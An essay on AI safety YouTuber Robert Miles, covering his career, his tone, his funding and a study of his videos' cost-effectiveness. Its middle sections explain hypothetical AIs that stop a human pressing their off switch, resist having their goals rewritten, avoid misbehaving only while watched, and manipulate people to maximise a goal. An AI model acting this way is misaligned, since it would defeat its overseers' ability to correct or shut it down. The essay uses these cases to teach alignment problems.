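# How Robert Miles explains AI alignment, and how his videos have been received

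## Who is Robert Miles, and why does he explain AI risk calmly and on YouTube?

Robert (Rob) Miles is a British science communicator who has spent more than a decade explaining AI alignment on YouTube. AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Miles worries most about alignment failures in artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. He thinks a misaligned AGI would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. He explains this calmly and on YouTube, a medium few academics would have chosen. He has given reasons for both choices and admits that both have drawbacks.

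Miles's worry is largely about AI that is general. Interviewed by Spencer Greenberg for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he explained this with AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. AlphaGo deals only with the Go board, so if its makers dislike what it does, they can turn it off and adjust it. A system that acts on the world at large can plan around being turned off, much as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's move, so its makers can't count on correcting a mistake in its goals later.

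### From a PhD to a YouTube channel

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. While still an undergraduate, he concluded that AGI was possible, would probably arrive in his lifetime and would not go well by default. He said this in August 2025 on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, in the episode *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. He began a PhD because he assumed that only researchers could work on solving the problem. His doctoral topic was in AI but unrelated to neural networks, and academic computer scientists at the time were barely discussing the danger that had led him to start the PhD. His early influences were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about AI risk online, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both of whom worked outside computer science departments.

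Shapira introduces Miles as a man who dropped out in 2011 to devote himself to AI safety communication, but Miles describes a less direct path. He started appearing on Computerphile, a YouTube channel on computer science, and talked there about AI safety (the wider effort to prevent harm from AI) because it interested him and hardly anyone else was bringing it up. He attributes part of his success to naivety. The idea of doing it for a living came to him "very gradually", once the Computerphile videos were doing well. By then he had practiced a lot on Reddit, answering strangers' questions on science forums and learning where people get bored or lost. He also took to heart a remark that being good at something feels like everyone else being inexplicably bad at it, and most explanations of technical ideas struck him as bad for no good reason.

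When he launched his own channel, *Robert Miles AI Safety*, he mentioned it on Computerphile, and viewers followed him. He remembers having a thousand subscribers before the channel had a thousand views. He also narrates Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. By 2021 he was running a podcast version of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, and helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute explain their work.

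In the notes to the AGI Show's *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Soroush Pour wrote that the channel had 145,000 subscribers and that its top video had about 600,000 views. Pour recorded the episode in November 2023 and released it in March 2024, so the count may be a few months older than the release date. In 2021 Greenberg mentioned videos with close to a million views, so he was probably including Computerphile. Abramovitch and Austin (2025) made a rough estimate of watch time in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by multiplying each video's views by its length and assuming that the average viewer watches a third of it. Their estimate was 31.6 million minutes for roughly ten years of Miles's videos, before he had sent them his own figures.

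### The case for a lowbrow medium

Miles argued to Greenberg that YouTube videos have more influence than their reputation suggests. People, and he admits he is one of them, say in conversation that "such and such a book" makes a point when they have never opened the book and only read a summary or a thread, or watched a video. They credit the highest-status source they think they can get away with, so anyone who judges from conversation how ideas spread will give too much credit to books and too little to videos. Communicators who make this mistake will crowd into the prestigious forms, which leaves more influence for those willing to work in a less prestigious one and accept, in his words, "a bit of a status hit".

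The first step is easy to believe. Greenberg supported it with an anecdote about a successful author who thinks that most buyers of his books read only a little of them and then discuss them at dinner parties. But neither man had numbers, and the argument needs some because a medium can have more influence than people admit and still not have very much. The argument is also hard to check. If it is right, people who changed their minds because of a video would tend to credit something more prestigious.

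Miles also called YouTube a neglected area for communication, but that description is now out of date. By September 2025 there were enough AI safety channels and podcasts for Abramovitch and Austin to rank them, and Rational Animations alone had told them it had received about $4.4 million in grants. A newcomer could no longer expect whatever advantage Miles got from being early.

Miles criticizes YouTube for the same reason he criticizes television, which is that advertising rewards whoever attracts the most viewers, and quality suffers. Patreon donations and grants let him ignore that incentive, and he treats YouTube as free video hosting. He told Greenberg that he runs the channel "pretty poorly". He sees no point in making a video on a topic if he could recommend someone else's, so he works slowly, often abandons videos halfway and publishes irregularly. He also thinks that people overestimate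 how much a presenter has to simplify, and that there is demand for more detail.

In 2021, it bothered Miles more that people could watch a video, enjoy it, have something to talk about at dinner and then carry on as before. His remedy was a Discord server, a group chat that then had about a hundred members, all paying supporters. A bot copied in questions from his YouTube comments, members worked out answers together, and the bot posted an answer back to YouTube once enough members had approved it. A member's vote counted for more if other members had approved that member's own answers. Because this rule was circular, Miles's software calculated the scores by solving a set of linear equations, with his own score fixed at one. This elaborate system shows how much he cared about the quality of what went out under his name, even in YouTube comments, where most people expect very little.

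### Calm and alarm

Miles gave up some standing by choosing YouTube, but his calm manner has protected the rest. The organisers of Engineering Safe AI, a series of meetups in Cambridge, took a similar tone when they chose him for their launch event. They mentioned existential risk in one sentence, then went straight on to describe a small but growing research field and the reading groups that would follow.

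Podcast hosts have often promoted their interviews with Miles in a more dramatic tone than his own. Machine Learning Street Talk titled its episode *There is a good chance this kills everyone* (2023), although the two-hour discussion covers the physical limits of computation, interpretability research and the theorems behind utility functions. Shapira's episode is subtitled "Humanity Isn't Ready for Superintelligence!" and opens with Miles saying that the heads of AI companies believe they are building a god and see a double-digit chance of causing extinction, a remark he makes nearly two hours into the conversation itself. The Futurati Podcast was more restrained and presented its interview as a case for taking AI safety seriously.

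These titles distort Miles less than they may seem to. The Street Talk hosts put theirs in quotation marks, as Miles's own words, and the line about building a god is certainly his. They put the starkest thing he said in the title. So the contrast is between his tone and his content, and Shapira pressed him on it.

Shapira's objection is called the "missing mood". He argued that people who study AI risk estimate an uncomfortably high chance of extinction, then discuss it as if they were sharing a fun research paper. He directed this criticism at the whole field, including himself. A listener who hears no fear may reasonably conclude that there is little to fear. He gave the example of an aircraft evacuation, for which he believes airlines train the crew to yell.

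Miles conceded part of this. He said that running in circles and screaming would, in a sense, be an appropriate response, and that he is surprised more people aren't doing it. But he thinks it would be the wrong job for him. He doesn't feel emotions very strongly as a rule, and when he tried some years ago to face the subject emotionally, its enormity paralysed him. He also has a strategic reason, which is that a person who screams is easy to dismiss. He said that if he had screamed and shouted from the beginning, he would not be in his current position. Many of the people who listen to him would have stopped. He wants others to sound the alarm, partly so that he can agree with them when they are right and correct them when they exaggerate.

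Miles was firm that his calm should not reassure anyone. He compared himself to the captain of the Titanic directing passengers to the boats, and asked, "are you not going to get into the lifeboats if I'm not crying?" He later revised the analogy to say that the ship hasn't hit anything yet, but is heading for a large iceberg, and he would like someone to steer. This is also why he dislikes the word "doom" in the podcast's name, which implies that the peril can't be escaped, when he considers it "very escapable".

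In the transcript, Shapira raises the idea of the missing mood, and Miles agrees only that somebody should be shouting, adding that it shouldn't be him. Shapira's written summary of the episode goes further, crediting Miles with having highlighted the missing mood and saying he acknowledged that a measured approach might lack something crucial.

Miles stays calm in order to be taken seriously, which is in tension with a criticism he made in the same conversation. He accused many people in the field of "a tremendous cowardice" because they keep back what they think for the same reason, and he said that he feels this pressure too and tries to resist it. The two positions are compatible if a speaker can stay calm without weakening the claim, and Miles does this fairly well. Asked for his P(doom), his probability that AI leads to catastrophe, he said that any figure from 10% to 90% was defensible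 and then objected to the question. If the engineers of a skyscraper were arguing over whether it had an 80% or a 3% chance of killing everyone inside, he said, they would already be having the wrong argument. They should be counting the nines after the decimal point in a 99-point-something percent chance that it is safe.

But Shapira worried that listeners take tone as evidence about content, and that an occasional disclaimer may not undo the effect of years of calm delivery. Both were guessing, Miles about what would have happened if he had shouted and Shapira about what viewers infer. Miles is probably right about his own audience, since people who seek out long technical explanations are likely to value a calm presenter. It is less clear that a calm voice suits viewers who haven't decided whether the subject deserves their attention.

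Miles also argued against making the debate more heated because that makes it harder to communicate clearly. To explain why AI might be an extinction risk, you first have to convince people that it could become enormously powerful. Some of them stop listening at that point and get excited about building it faster.

### Towards politics

By August 2025 Miles had begun to change what he talked about, more than how he talked about it. He told Shapira that he had become more political, "but small p political". He thought the outcome now depended more on what people do than on the technical questions, which still interested him most but were possibly no longer the most useful thing to talk about. He was planning videos that explain why claims he keeps hearing are wrong, and he had one coming on why AGI will differ in kind from earlier technologies even though current AI does not.

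This was a shift of emphasis. Miles pointed to *10 Reasons to Ignore AI Safety*, an older video that goes through arguments he considers bad. In early 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, he had said on Computerphile that he feared an arms race between AI developers. lethalintelligence recirculated the clip in *Curb your AI safety*, commenting that his worst fears seemed to have come true in 2025.

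Shapira compared the move with MIRI's shift from technical research to asking how civilisation should cope with a problem its staff no longer expect to solve in time. Miles thinks the problem is more tractable than they do. He is pessimistic mainly about whether our civilisation is on track to solve it, rather than whether people could in principle.

In *AI Safety Career Advice! (And So Can You!)*, a 2025 video, Miles encouraged viewers to take up technical safety work and mentioned the safety teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Shapira objected that such teams give cover to companies in a reckless race by making the problem look like something a department can handle. Miles replied that as long as the companies exist, people who understand the danger should work there, provided they are brave enough to blow the whistle. He would also support an international halt to frontier AGI development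 under a treaty that could be properly enforced and had a clear condition for ending the halt. He finds the slogan "pause AI" too blunt and said any protest sign of his would be "mostly footnote". He wants most AI to keep improving and objects mainly to general-purpose agents, especially those that can help with AI research.

The new direction suits Miles less well than the old one in at least one respect, because it takes him from technical questions to politics and public debate. He described his picture of the technical side as well informed and fairly stable, but said his picture of politics and public debate swings wildly with his blood sugar, his sleep and the time he has been spending on X.

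One difficulty with rebuttal videos is that their maker chooses the opponent. Miles told Shapira that he doesn't want to pick out the worst arguments to mock, and that he keeps looking for good ones and would love to be wrong. He also called most of what he finds on the other side "cope". When Shapira named Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose as sceptics who have read the arguments for catastrophe and answer them with some sophistication, Miles said he had talked to all of these people to some extent and probably should be engaging with them more.

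## How does he turn a technical problem into a story?

Miles usually starts with a machine that has one dull job and causes trouble because it does that job so well. His best-known example is a robot that makes tea. In *AI "stop button" problem*, Miles (2017) asked how anyone could build a working off switch into an AGI. He explained the tea robot again in his 2021 interview for Clearer Thinking.

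The robot is an AGI with a body, and you want it to put a cup of tea on your desk. Miles lets you assume that you have managed to define a cup of tea, which would itself be hard. A vase on a narrow plinth stands between the robot and the kitchen. You never mentioned the vase, so the robot knocks it over. You rush to press the stop button, but the robot stops you because you won't get any tea if you press the button.

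### What the tea robot teaches

For any of this to happen, the robot has to be an agent, but it doesn't need to be conscious or bad-tempered. In *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*, an episode of Ben Byford's Machine Ethics podcast, Miles defined an agent as a thing that has a goal and chooses its actions to further that goal (Byford and Miles, 2021). A thermostat just about qualifies. If you make the room too warm, it turns on the air conditioning, so in a sense it works against you.

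The tea robot's goal is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Outcomes with tea on the desk get a 1 and all others get a 0. The robot predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one whose outcome has the highest number.

The vase appears nowhere in this rule. Tea scores 1 whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot has no reason to step around it. Miles calls this the specification problem, meaning that what you said is not what you meant. You could add the vase to the rule, but then you would have to add everything else you care about. He told Greenberg that a system that protects the twenty things that matter most to you can still sacrifice the twenty-first.

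Miles uses the stop button to introduce instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. The robot was not given a survival instinct, but it keeps you away from the button because if it is off, no tea arrives and the outcome scores 0. He explains the general idea with money. One person wants to cure cancer, another wants a good stamp collection and a third wants to win a marathon, and all of them would be glad of some money. You can therefore predict that a stranger will be pleased to receive money without knowing their goals.

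He tells a nastier story to explain why an agent would protect its goals from change. In it, a pill would make you perfectly satisfied with life, provided that you killed your children. You would be delighted afterwards, even in prison, but no parent would take the pill because they judge it by the goals they have now. An AI system would have the same reason to resist a programmer who wanted to rewrite its goals.

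A smarter robot makes the problem worse, because it can work out that you would switch it off for breaking the vase. It walks around the vase while you are near the button, but stops avoiding the vase once you can no longer reach the button.

The obvious fix is to give the robot some reward for being switched off. If tea is worth 1 and being off is worth 0.5, the robot still prefers tea, so it still fights you. If being off is worth 2, the robot presses the button itself. Making the two equal doesn't help much either. Making tea can go wrong and pressing a button almost never does, so a robot that weighs outcomes by their probability would press the button.

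Viewers argued about repairs like these in a comment thread on the website Boing Boing, *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*. One was disappointed by the video and thought a few simple exceptions in the code would deal with all of Miles's concerns. Another replied that tea was obviously a stand-in for a more complex and useful goal, and that if the button is even slightly less desirable than the tea, the robot crushes the baby. The 2017 version had a baby in the robot's path, which the 2021 version replaces with a vase. The logic is the same, and the vase is probably the better choice because people can think about a broken vase without getting upset.

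Miles develops the robot story by working through ways people might fix the robot. Greenberg asked about limiting how much an AI system can change the world, so Miles imagined telling the robot to fetch the tea and otherwise leave everything as it was. It now steps around the vase and puts the tea container back in the cupboard. But a colleague is in the kitchen making coffee, which changes the kitchen, so the robot has to stop her. You could instead tell the robot to keep the world close to how it would have been if it had done nothing. The colleague then gets her coffee, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the system is driving a car at 70 miles an hour.

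The second rule also defeats the purpose of the tea. You asked for a cup of tea but never said that you were thirsty, cold and short of caffeine. The robot therefore tries to bring you the tea and keep you in that state, since that is how you would have been without it.

The joke also shows why Miles isn't enthusiastic about the approach. Whether a change matters depends on what people value. He wouldn't care if a robot came back from an errand with a different £10 note, but he would care if it replaced something of sentimental value with an identical copy. Penalising only the harmful changes therefore requires the knowledge of human values that the approach was meant to avoid needing.

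### Stamps and bank balances

Before the tea robot, Miles described a stamp collector in Computerphile's eight-minute video *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015). The device predicts how many stamps would result from each combination of data it could send over the internet, then sends the combination that would bring in the most. Because it could always get more stamps, a sufficiently powerful stamp collector would turn the whole world into stamps.

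Many viewers objected that anything so single-minded would have to be stupid. Miles answered them in a later video with a conversation about a coat. It's snowing, so you ought to put one on, because it's cold. He keeps asking why that matters until he gets to freezing to death, and even then the advice follows only if you add that you ought to stay alive. This is the philosopher David Hume's point that you can never derive how the world ought to be solely from facts about how it is.

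Miles then uses "intelligence" to mean skill at answering factual questions, such as how the world works and what would happen if you took a particular action. The stamp collector is extremely good at this. It even understands human ethics perfectly, and uses that knowledge to manipulate people into giving it stamps. Its behaviour is stupid only if you assume it wants what people want, just as looking for a pogo stick is stupid if you want to get to a distant town but may be sensible if you want to have fun. The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The story makes a good case that such a machine is possible, but offers much less evidence about whether anyone is likely to build one.

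Partway through the 2021 Clearer Thinking interview, Miles said, "Let's ditch the tea example because I don't like it", and put the AI in charge of a company instead. The system's utility is the amount of money in a bank account. Money, time, matter and energy are all limited, so there is nearly always something the system could sacrifice to raise the balance a little more. A cleverer system can find more of these trades. If it found and made all of them, nobody would want to live in the resulting world.

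Greenberg suggested setting the utility to the balance or $1 million, whichever is smaller, so the system would gain nothing from a second million. Miles objected, first, that a system certain of its results would be indifferent between all the plans that reach $1 million, including ones that involve hacking the bank or stealing. Second, a real system can't be certain, so a more realistic model is an expected utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Even with the cap, that agent could keep trying to become more certain that it had $1 million.

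Miles gave no probabilities for this, so these are illustrative. If failure counts as zero, a plan with a 99% chance of reaching $1 million has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and a plan with a 99.9999% chance has an expected utility of 999,999. The system prefers the second plan, however much time or electricity it takes, because the utility function includes only the balance.

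One way to get from the first figure to the second is to keep checking. A check helps only if the system can fix whatever it finds wrong, so suppose that each check catches nine out of ten of the remaining failures and the system corrects them. The first check raises the expected utility from 990,000 to 999,000, the second to 999,900, the third to 999,990 and the fourth to 999,999. A fifth would add only 0.9. A person would have stopped by then, but for the system 0.9 is reason enough to continue, and so is the 0.09 after that. Miles imagines it building more and more redundant machinery to check again. Or it might greatly overshoot, because a plan that brings in between a billion and a trillion dollars is a very reliable way of getting at least a million.

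The obsessive checking also appears in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a forum post about systems that make paperclips, so it isn't Miles's own invention. In the post, a system with capped utility obsessively counts the paperclips it already has. The post compares it with a satisficer, a system that is content once its expected utility is high enough. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the target is 9, the satisficer can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 is 9. This seems to avoid endless checking, but a satisficer that can alter itself may find that becoming a maximiser is an easy way to hit its target.

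Miles told Greenberg that a capped system is "just as problematic" as one without a cap, which goes a little too far. One viewer asked whether it would be at least slightly less dangerous, and there is good reason to think so. Without a cap, a 1% chance of a trillion dollars is worth 10 billion, so the system should give up a safe million to take the gamble. With a cap of a million, the same gamble is worth only 10,000, and almost any ordinary business plan beats it. A capped system therefore has less reason to try something desperate with a small chance of success. But Miles is right that the cap doesn't guarantee safety, which was the point of the example.

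### Science fiction

Miles's channel focuses on safety research rather than science fiction, but his examples often resemble science fiction. He conceded this in 2021, saying that if you assume a superintelligent maximiser, you always end up in "wacky sci-fi territory".

He also told Greenberg that he finds it hard to give specific examples because they all sound silly. Nobody would create an AGI and ask it to collect stamps, and the system probably wouldn't do what he describes, because his idea is unlikely to be the best plan available. This makes it awkward for him to explain the problem through stories, since he has the least confidence in their most vivid details.

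He uses the examples anyway, for two reasons. The first, which Greenberg suggested and he agreed with, is that they show there are many ways to score well that the designer wouldn't want, and the designer can't be sure the system will avoid them all. They aren't forecasts. A more realistic example, such as Greenberg's of a hedge fund with an AI running its trades, makes the same point and sounds less silly.

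The other reason is that the perfect maximiser is an idealisation. Miles acknowledged that nothing in the real world behaves like one. But he argued that if designers are trying to approximate it, these problems will appear more the closer they get, so it makes sense to ask what the ideal version would do. This reason supports more of his argument than the first, but it depends on real systems getting closer to the ideal as they improve, which some critics dispute.

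He can improvise these stories. When Byford and Miles discussed goals that don't involve people much, Byford proposed a machine called Rob-3000 to predict tomorrow's weather. Miles said that giving this task to an AGI would probably be apocalyptic. More sensors improve forecasts, so any square inch of the planet that isn't a sensor would be wasted. People are also unpredictable, and a system with the goal of forecasting accurately over the long term would have a reason to reduce that unpredictability.

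Miles qualified this story in two ways. He said that a narrow system could predict the weather very well, so nobody needs an AGI for it, and that an AGI that only ever cared about the next day might be all right. These qualifications matter more to the argument than the image of a planet covered in sensors, which makes them easy to forget.

Miles also answers people who dismiss AGI because it sounds like science fiction. He says most science fiction predictions don't come true, but every important prediction that did come true sounded like science fiction, because it involved technology that didn't exist yet. He thinks people confuse these two statements. He told Byford it would be convenient if you could judge a complex claim by its literary genre, but you have to think about the claim itself.

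If every big technological change sounds like science fiction in advance, as Miles claims, then sounding like science fiction can't count against a prediction of big change. But he also accepts that most of these predictions fail, which is a good reason to start out sceptical about any particular one. His answer stops people from rejecting the argument about AI before they have examined it, but it doesn't show that the argument is right.

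### Jokes and plain speech

Many of Miles's jokes help explain his ideas. To show that the future always seems weird, he asked Byford to imagine telling someone 50 or 100 years ago about smartphones. He first said that everyone would carry a computer a million times more powerful than all the computers then on Earth. Then he suggested leaving out the context and saying only that almost everyone would have "infinite, free pornography", which would have sounded unlikely but came true.

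He is equally blunt with viewers who insist that the stamp collector isn't truly intelligent. He tells them they can define the word however they like, "but you're still dead". The joke moves the discussion from what to call the machine to what he cares about, which is what it can do. Other jokes are just for fun. His Discord bot is called Stampy, after the stamp collector, and members approve answers with little stamps. At the end of the Machine Ethics episode, after nearly an hour on utopia and apocalypse, Byford asked what excited and scared him about the future. Miles said it was like being asked how he felt apart from the biggest possible negative and the biggest possible positive.

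Miles thinks more people should write the way he talks. In an online discussion about whether engaging writing is worth the extra effort, he replied that most people would find a slightly more conversational style quicker and easier to write than the slightly formal one that has become normal. Most writers could therefore move "downhill from here on both effort and boringness". He allowed that polished, highly engaging writing may take more work. His advice is plausible for someone writing a forum post, who can stop trying to sound serious, but his own videos are the polished kind that takes more work.

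### How the videos get made

Miles told Shapira that repeated practice on Reddit taught him which questions people would ask, so that he could answer them in advance, and that there may be no substitute for that sort of repetition. The practice shows in his stories. The coat conversation and the attempts to repair the tea robot both go through a viewer's likely objections.

The same practice may be why he thinks people overestimate how much they have to simplify. He told Shapira that the core ideas of alignment aren't complicated and are interesting enough without decoration. His advice was "Just say the thing", and he said he could simplify a lot without including a false sentence. The tea robot example fits this description fairly well. The setting is very simple, but the robot still has a utility function, a choice between actions and a reason to resist being switched off, and a viewer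 can follow all of them without knowing the terms.

Shapira found the result disarming because Miles sounds as if he isn't trying. But Miles writes his scripts carefully, edits them, and cuts the recordings tightly. He said he is much less coherent without this work and gets nervous in interviews about saying something stupid. His method is rougher in interviews. For instance, he leaves the tea example halfway through an argument and returns to it later when he needs it.

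Some of this care comes from how nervous Miles was at the beginning. He told Greenberg that he worried a lot about saying the wrong thing and making matters worse. He went ahead because the subject was so interesting that somebody else would have made the videos if he hadn't, and he hoped to be more careful than that person. He saw a similar argument for letting safety-minded people work on AGI, but Greenberg pointed out that if several groups each decide they can't trust the others to build it, the result could be an arms race. The reasoning is safer for videos, because a second careful person making them does no harm.

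The care also helps explain his irregular schedule. At the end of the video about the coat, Miles apologised for a gap in his output and said he planned to release a video every two weeks, but he didn't keep to that schedule.

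## What do researchers, funders and viewers say, and how strong is the evidence of influence?

Miles can work slowly partly because of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It gave him $39,000 in 2019, $60,000 in 2020, $82,000 in 2022 and $121,575 in 2023. When he applied for the first grant, Miles said he wanted to show technically minded young people that AI safety was a real field with hard open problems and jobs to fill. Given that aim, a good test of his influence is whether viewers went on to work in the field. Some say they did, but it's hard to tell how many.

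### The funder's reasons

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the first two grants, liked that Miles presents alignment as a technical problem, mostly in computer science, rather than a political one. He also thought Miles cared more about explaining well than about getting views, and called his explanations "simple and accurate". Miles often asks researchers at places like DeepMind and MIRI which concepts need better explanations. Habryka credits him with coining "corrigibility", the field's word for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

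Habryka's reservation in 2019 was about an earlier proposal for Miles to make videos for an organisation called RAISE. Habryka had doubts about the product RAISE was developing and preferred that Miles make his own videos. One of Habryka's reasons for the grant applies a little less now, since Miles describes himself as more political than he used to be.

The Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report treats the second grant mostly as a renewal and repeats the earlier reasons. It adds that average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to more than 100,000. Habryka also wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had discovered it through Miles's channel. That is weaker than an estimate of 15%, and he cited no survey.

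Habryka also thought the grant might do harm, because rapid growth could make the field harder to coordinate, spread bad ideas and bring in people without the background or talent to contribute much. He put the chance that growth was bad for the field at 5% or more. If it was, more successful videos would do more harm, but he trusted Miles to notice this and change course.

The Long-Term Future Fund already shared Miles's concern about AI. Six of the eight grants in the same regular round went to work on AI safety or AI risk, and some donors had told the fund they were surprised by how many such grants it made. EA Funds has since announced a Transformative AI Fund in its place, in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The Long-Term Future Fund's support for Miles is good evidence that people who worry about AI think he represents them well, but little evidence of how he comes across to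 anyone else.

Some of the money paid for other work. The fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers payouts over the preceding sixteen months, lists $54,962 for Miles to take on more fellows at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety. It also lists $100,000 for Conor Sullivan to develop and market a video game explaining the "Stop Button Problem". Sullivan's entry doesn't mention Miles, but it uses the same name for the problem as Miles's 2017 video, which may be a small sign of how far his version had spread.

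### Praise from other video makers

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, wrote in a comment on the study *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that "a large chunk of people in AI safety" name Miles as their entry point. He gave Miles as an example to argue that long videos do more than short ones to change what people do. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, agreed that many people in the community had learned about AI safety from Miles, but argued that the study rated Miles too highly.

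Both men make videos on the same subject and appear in the same ranking, so they had little reason to flatter him. But they are insiders, and neither gave a count. A reader of the study's Substack edition placed Miles's channel "at the top end of the distribution curve" and argued that other channels therefore shouldn't be measured against it.

### Minutes per dollar

The study they were all discussing is the most detailed attempt here to measure his influence. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published it in September 2025 and described it as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, after the organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Chen works with Manifund, a funding platform that already supports AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for people who make them. Abramovitch helps decide where some of Manifund's money goes. Both had a practical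 use for the answer, but also a reason to hope that videos would do well.

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The first three terms give the time people spent watching. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for someone more likely to affect what happens, such as a gifted student choosing a career. Fidelity covers how important the message is and how well it gets across. Alignment of message, which is unrelated to AI alignment, ranges from 1 if the video gives exactly the message the scorer would want to send to −1 if it gives the opposite.

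For Miles, Abramovitch started with about 31.6 million viewer-minutes and assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million in total. This comes to about 32 minutes per dollar. By comparison, paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes per dollar.

He then scored Miles's audience at 12. Miles's fidelity score was 1 because his average video was the standard for that factor. Trazzi complained that his own channel's overall score of 0.2 was 60 times lower than Miles's, which puts Miles's overall score at 12 and suggests that his alignment score was also 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch wrote that good AI safety channels get roughly 150 to 300.

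Miles replied four days after publication that these inputs badly understated his cost-effectiveness. YouTube had recorded 46.4 million minutes of viewing on his own channel, 47% more than the estimate. If the study had the views and lengths right, his viewers watched nearly half of each video on average, whereas Abramovitch had assumed a third. The estimate also left out his Computerphile videos. Miles had an AI model adapt the study's script to cover them, and estimated another 97.3 million minutes. He put his total funding at about $300,000.

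These corrections make a large difference to the unadjusted result, in minutes per dollar:

| Watch time counted | Cost of $1 million | Cost of $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate (31.6 million minutes) | 32 | 105 |
| His own channel's records (46.4 million) | 46 | 155 |
| His channel plus Computerphile (143.7 million) | 144 | 479 |

The figure of 479 is too high. Computerphile has its own costs and had an audience that Miles didn't have to build, and he made some of his videos there before he had any funding. Miles gave a lower total of 121.2 million minutes that excludes those early videos. He also admitted that he hadn't kept good track of his grants, and he took the $300,000 figure from an AI research tool. That figure almost exactly matches the four Long-Term Future Fund grants, so it probably leaves out other income, such as Patreon donations.

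Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles gave up while funding himself. Abramovitch had also counted other creators' unpaid time as a cost, so this is at least consistent, although $100,000 a year was a guess. Of the six figures, 46 probably follows the study's rules most closely. It is a respectable result but far below 379, and most of the gap comes from the score of 12 for his audience.

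### The poll behind the 12

That score came out of an argument over whether the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel should count as an AI safety YouTuber. Chen thought he should, so Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first. Three said they work in AI safety because of his videos, although Abramovitch had written more cautiously in the study that a few people had such careers "at least partially" because of him. Abramovitch was surprised by how often Miles came up, given Miles's view counts.

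Abramovitch later explained that he had messaged four acquaintances who work in AI safety and asked about 46 other people he met over three days at Mox, a venue where this community gathers, and at an event called Taco Tuesday. He accepted that this biased the poll towards San Francisco and AI safety. Since he didn't report how many of the 46 work in the field, his result of three out of 50 doesn't give the share of AI safety workers who came in through Miles.

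The inference also has a problem, which Trazzi pointed out. The poll suggests that people close to AI safety tend to know Miles, but the audience score depends on whether people who watch Miles tend to be valuable to AI safety. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of his roughly 145,000 subscribers had gone into the field, they would be enough to make him the obvious answer at any San Francisco meetup, but they would be less than 1% of his subscribers.

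Trazzi also explained the poll more simply, saying that Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few on the list who shows his face. He thought it excessive to give Miles three times the audience score of Rational Animations, which got a 4. If Miles also got a 4, his original result would fall from 379 to about 126, below the range for good channels. Comparing the two audiences is awkward because Miles narrates Rational Animations, so some of its viewers have been listening to him.

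Abramovitch has a better argument for the 12 than the poll. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, whose audience Abramovitch described as largely young people who enjoy technical problems in their spare time. Trading firms pay heavily to advertise to such people. He also pointed out that average income in the United States is about seven times the world average, so even a crude measure based on income would give an ordinary American a 7. He and Chen had considered a much higher score for Miles but lowered it. These points reasonably support a score well above 1, but they don't show whether it should be 5 or 50.

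### Fidelity and length

The fidelity score can't show that Miles's videos are accurate, because it compares them with themselves. Abramovitch called the choice of standard "somewhat arbitrary" in effect, and said he was looking for a better one. The scores record his opinion that a minute of any other channel on the list is worth at most half a minute of Miles's. He had watched a great deal of AI safety video to form that opinion, but it is one person's, and it mixes importance with clarity. Checking whether Miles's explanations are correct would require comparing them with the technical work.

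Michael Dickens, another commenter, objected to counting minutes at all. He suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, which would mean the study overrates long videos. He re-ranked the ten channels by views per dollar, without quality scores. Miles came seventh, with 7 views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok account came first, with 217. Dickens also combined views and minutes in two different ways, and Miles came eighth both times.

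Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. He thought the value of extra minutes falls only slightly, and that people often need one to three years of engagement before a major career change. That seems right for the students Miles wants to recruit, but it is less convincing for the general public. Many of them may never have heard the argument, so a short introduction could be worth a lot to them.

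Dickens also did his recount before Miles posted his corrections. If Miles's costs were $300,000, his 7 views per dollar would become about 23, level with the podcast Cognitive Revolution in fifth place. His ranking depends a good deal on whether his unpaid years count as a cost.

### Measuring what viewers learned

Several readers thought the study measured the wrong thing. One, posting as lilly, compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. Abramovitch largely agreed about the goal. He said funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and that watch time is an imperfect proxy for these.

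Some of these outcomes can be counted. Trazzi cited a video by Siliconversations, a small channel, that urged viewers to email their political representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. Miles's videos mostly explain ideas and rarely ask for anything so specific. But his 2025 careers video links to advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that could check whether more people came to it afterwards.

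The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, posting as Otto, described surveys that measure how many people change their view on whether AI is an existential risk after seeing a news article or video. On average, 22% changed their view and kept the new one. Using the same method on Miles's videos would measure his influence much better than counting minutes watched, especially if the surveys included people who hadn't chosen to watch him.

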